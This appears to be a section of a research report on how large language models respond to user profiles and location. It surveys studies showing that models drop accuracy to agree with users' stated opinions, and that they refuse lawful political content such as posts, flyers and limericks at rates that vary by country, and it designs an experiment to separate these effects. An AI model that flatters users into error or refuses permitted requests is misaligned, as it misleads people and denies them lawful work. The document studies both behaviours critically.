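*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a test of nine models, provides the clearest evidence that a user profile changes an answer's tone more than its facts. When the user stated an opinion about the answer to a difficult philosophy question, accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points without a profile and 15 points with one. For eight of the nine models, a profile made no significant difference to how often they agreed with a user's mistake. In open-ended conversations, however, personalization increased emotional validation.

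These exam questions had correct answers. Whether abortion should be legal has no agreed answer, so a model can follow the user's politics just by choosing which arguments to include. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this problem. Participants read explanations of ten American political topics and rated how similar each was to their own views. A high rating shows that participants recognized their politics in the text, but not whether the model left out or changed any facts.

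How the model learns about the user also matters. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users who state an opinion from users who give only a label, such as a political identity. With only a label, the model has to guess the user's opinion from a stereotype in order to agree with it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) never tells ChatGPT the user's politics, so the model can only infer them. These distinctions are useful to test because European data protection law and OpenAI's Model Spec both call for caution with inferred beliefs.

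The data are still limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) used invented chat histories in English, and about 73% of its personas had no political affiliation. None of the results above isolates the effect of a user's religion, so they don't show how common it is for a model to assume, for example, that a Catholic opposes abortion.

### Lawful requests that models refuse

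The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has measured how models handle controversial but legal speech. Its 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, covers the AI laws of six jurisdictions and the practices of eight companies. For the chapter on models, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent each company's model the same 64 prompts in English. Twenty-four asked for the arguments behind a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Topics included Taiwan's sovereignty, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. The researchers counted an answer as acceptance even if it added counterarguments, but not if it contradicted the request.

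| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek have the same total for different reasons. GPT-5 would give the arguments for any position on the list but often declined to write them as a post. DeepSeek refused arguments only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. American law protects a political post as strongly as a list of arguments, so it can't explain GPT-5's and Claude's refusals to write posts.

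Models accepted a larger share of prompts in 2025 than in 2024. Google's acceptance rate rose from 46% to 91%, Anthropic's from 36% to 73% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%, although the later test used more prompts. The researchers tried each prompt only once, without any user profile, and newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested. They found that companies' written policies were too vague to predict refusals. Only Mistral AI precisely listed the groups that its hate speech rules protect.

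In March 2026, the Oversight Board found that some American models' refusal rates depended heavily on which country a request concerned. On average, the ten models tested refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the five permissive places and 34% of those about the five restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board lists as Sonnet 4, refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, compared with 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 refused nearly the same share for both groups, at 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

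### Four causes of the same refusal

In the Board's test, Gemini refused to make a flyer about Thailand's king and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Claude said it couldn't make such flyers about any political leader, but it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. The provider may be obeying a law or following its own policy, or the model may have picked up a pattern from its training data or made an error.

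| Cause | What to change in the test | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | The user's location, with the prompt, language and profile fixed | Refusals start or stop at the border |
| Company policy | The location, and the type of content requested | The same refusals everywhere, on content the company's rules describe |
| Training data | The language, or the training data of an open model | Answers shift with the language or the added data, even without outside filters |
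| Error | The wording, and the number of repetitions | Refusals come and go without a pattern, or disappear when the prompt gives more context |

Some refusals are easy to misread. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that a model may decline to discuss a politician because it lacks information about them. Apparent technical failures can also hide a filter. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 queries returned errors, but about 70% of those errors concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and two Mistral models produced all of the errors on that topic. Random faults would be unlikely to cluster like that. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's own service is more explicit and sometimes returns the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

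Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse requests for criticism because they mistake them for calls to protest. They asked the models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. The three models that completed the task correctly classified 95% of the requests for criticism as involving no organizing, so this confusion didn't explain their refusals. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was developers being overcautious about the law, safety training spreading to related subjects, or the training data.

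Even a perfect location test cannot always show whether a law caused a refusal. A Chinese provider that must pass the state's tests before release may train the required refusals into the model, which will then refuse in Berlin as well as Shanghai. To an outside tester, these refusals look the same as company policy, and only the provider's records could show why it trained the model that way. OpenAI's promise to mark content omitted for legal reasons would help with ChatGPT, if researchers can confirm that the company keeps it.

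### A test of profile and location together

None of the studies above varies a user's profile and location together. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) comes closest, because it tests whether user biographies shift answers on political issues in several national contexts, but it doesn't vary the user's location. Moscato and colleagues combined personalized models with a legal filter but didn't compare different countries' laws.

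The smallest useful experiment needs two profiles, two locations and two requests. The main request should be illegal in one location, lawful in the other and acceptable under the company's own policy. Holocaust denial wouldn't work, because OpenAI's rules probably require a refusal everywhere. Nor would the Taiwan essay work for the main American chatbots, because they aren't officially available in mainland China.

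An insulting limerick about President Erdoğan would work better. Insulting him is a crime in Turkey but legal in the United States, and when the Oversight Board requested flyers against him by name, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all of them. The control request would be the same limerick about the president of an invented country. One stored profile would record that the user opposes Erdoğan, the other would record that the user supports him, and everything else would be identical. All conversations would be in English in the consumer app, with an internet address that matches the account country.

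Let $r$ be the refusal rate for the Erdoğan limerick. The quantity of interest is how much the effect of location depends on the profile:

$$D=(r_{\text{opponent, Turkey}}-r_{\text{opponent, US}})-(r_{\text{supporter, Turkey}}-r_{\text{supporter, US}})$$

As an invented example, suppose the model refuses both users 10% of the time in the United States, but in Turkey refuses the opponent 30% of the time and the supporter 60%. Then $D=20-50=-30$ percentage points. The provider restricts the limerick in Turkey, but an opponent's profile weakens the restriction. Under the three-tier model, a legal limit should raise refusals in Turkey by the same amount for both users, so $D$ should be close to zero. A positive $D$ would mean the system is stricter with people whose politics suggest they might break the law.

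To have an 80% chance of detecting a $D$ of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level, each combination needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 4\times 0.25}{0.20^2}=196$$

answers. This cautiously assumes refusal rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. With eight combinations, the total is 1,568 answers per model. The researchers could write 49 versions of each request and collect four answers to each version in every combination. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other, so a careful team would run a pilot and might need more.

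Two people who don't know the user's profile or location should score each answer as complete, softened, evasive, refused or blocked by a filter. Counting only refusals would miss the difference if one user got a limerick that gently teases Erdoğan and the other got one that insults him.

A full comparison of the European Union, China, India and the United States would be larger. If one EU country represents the Union, four locations, three profiles (for, against and blank) and four requests (the three test requests and a control) make 48 combinations, or 9,408 answers per model. The comparison would also need a service that operates in all four places. Using a Chinese chatbot for Shanghai and an American one elsewhere would change the provider along with the location, so researchers couldn't tell which had caused a difference in the answers.
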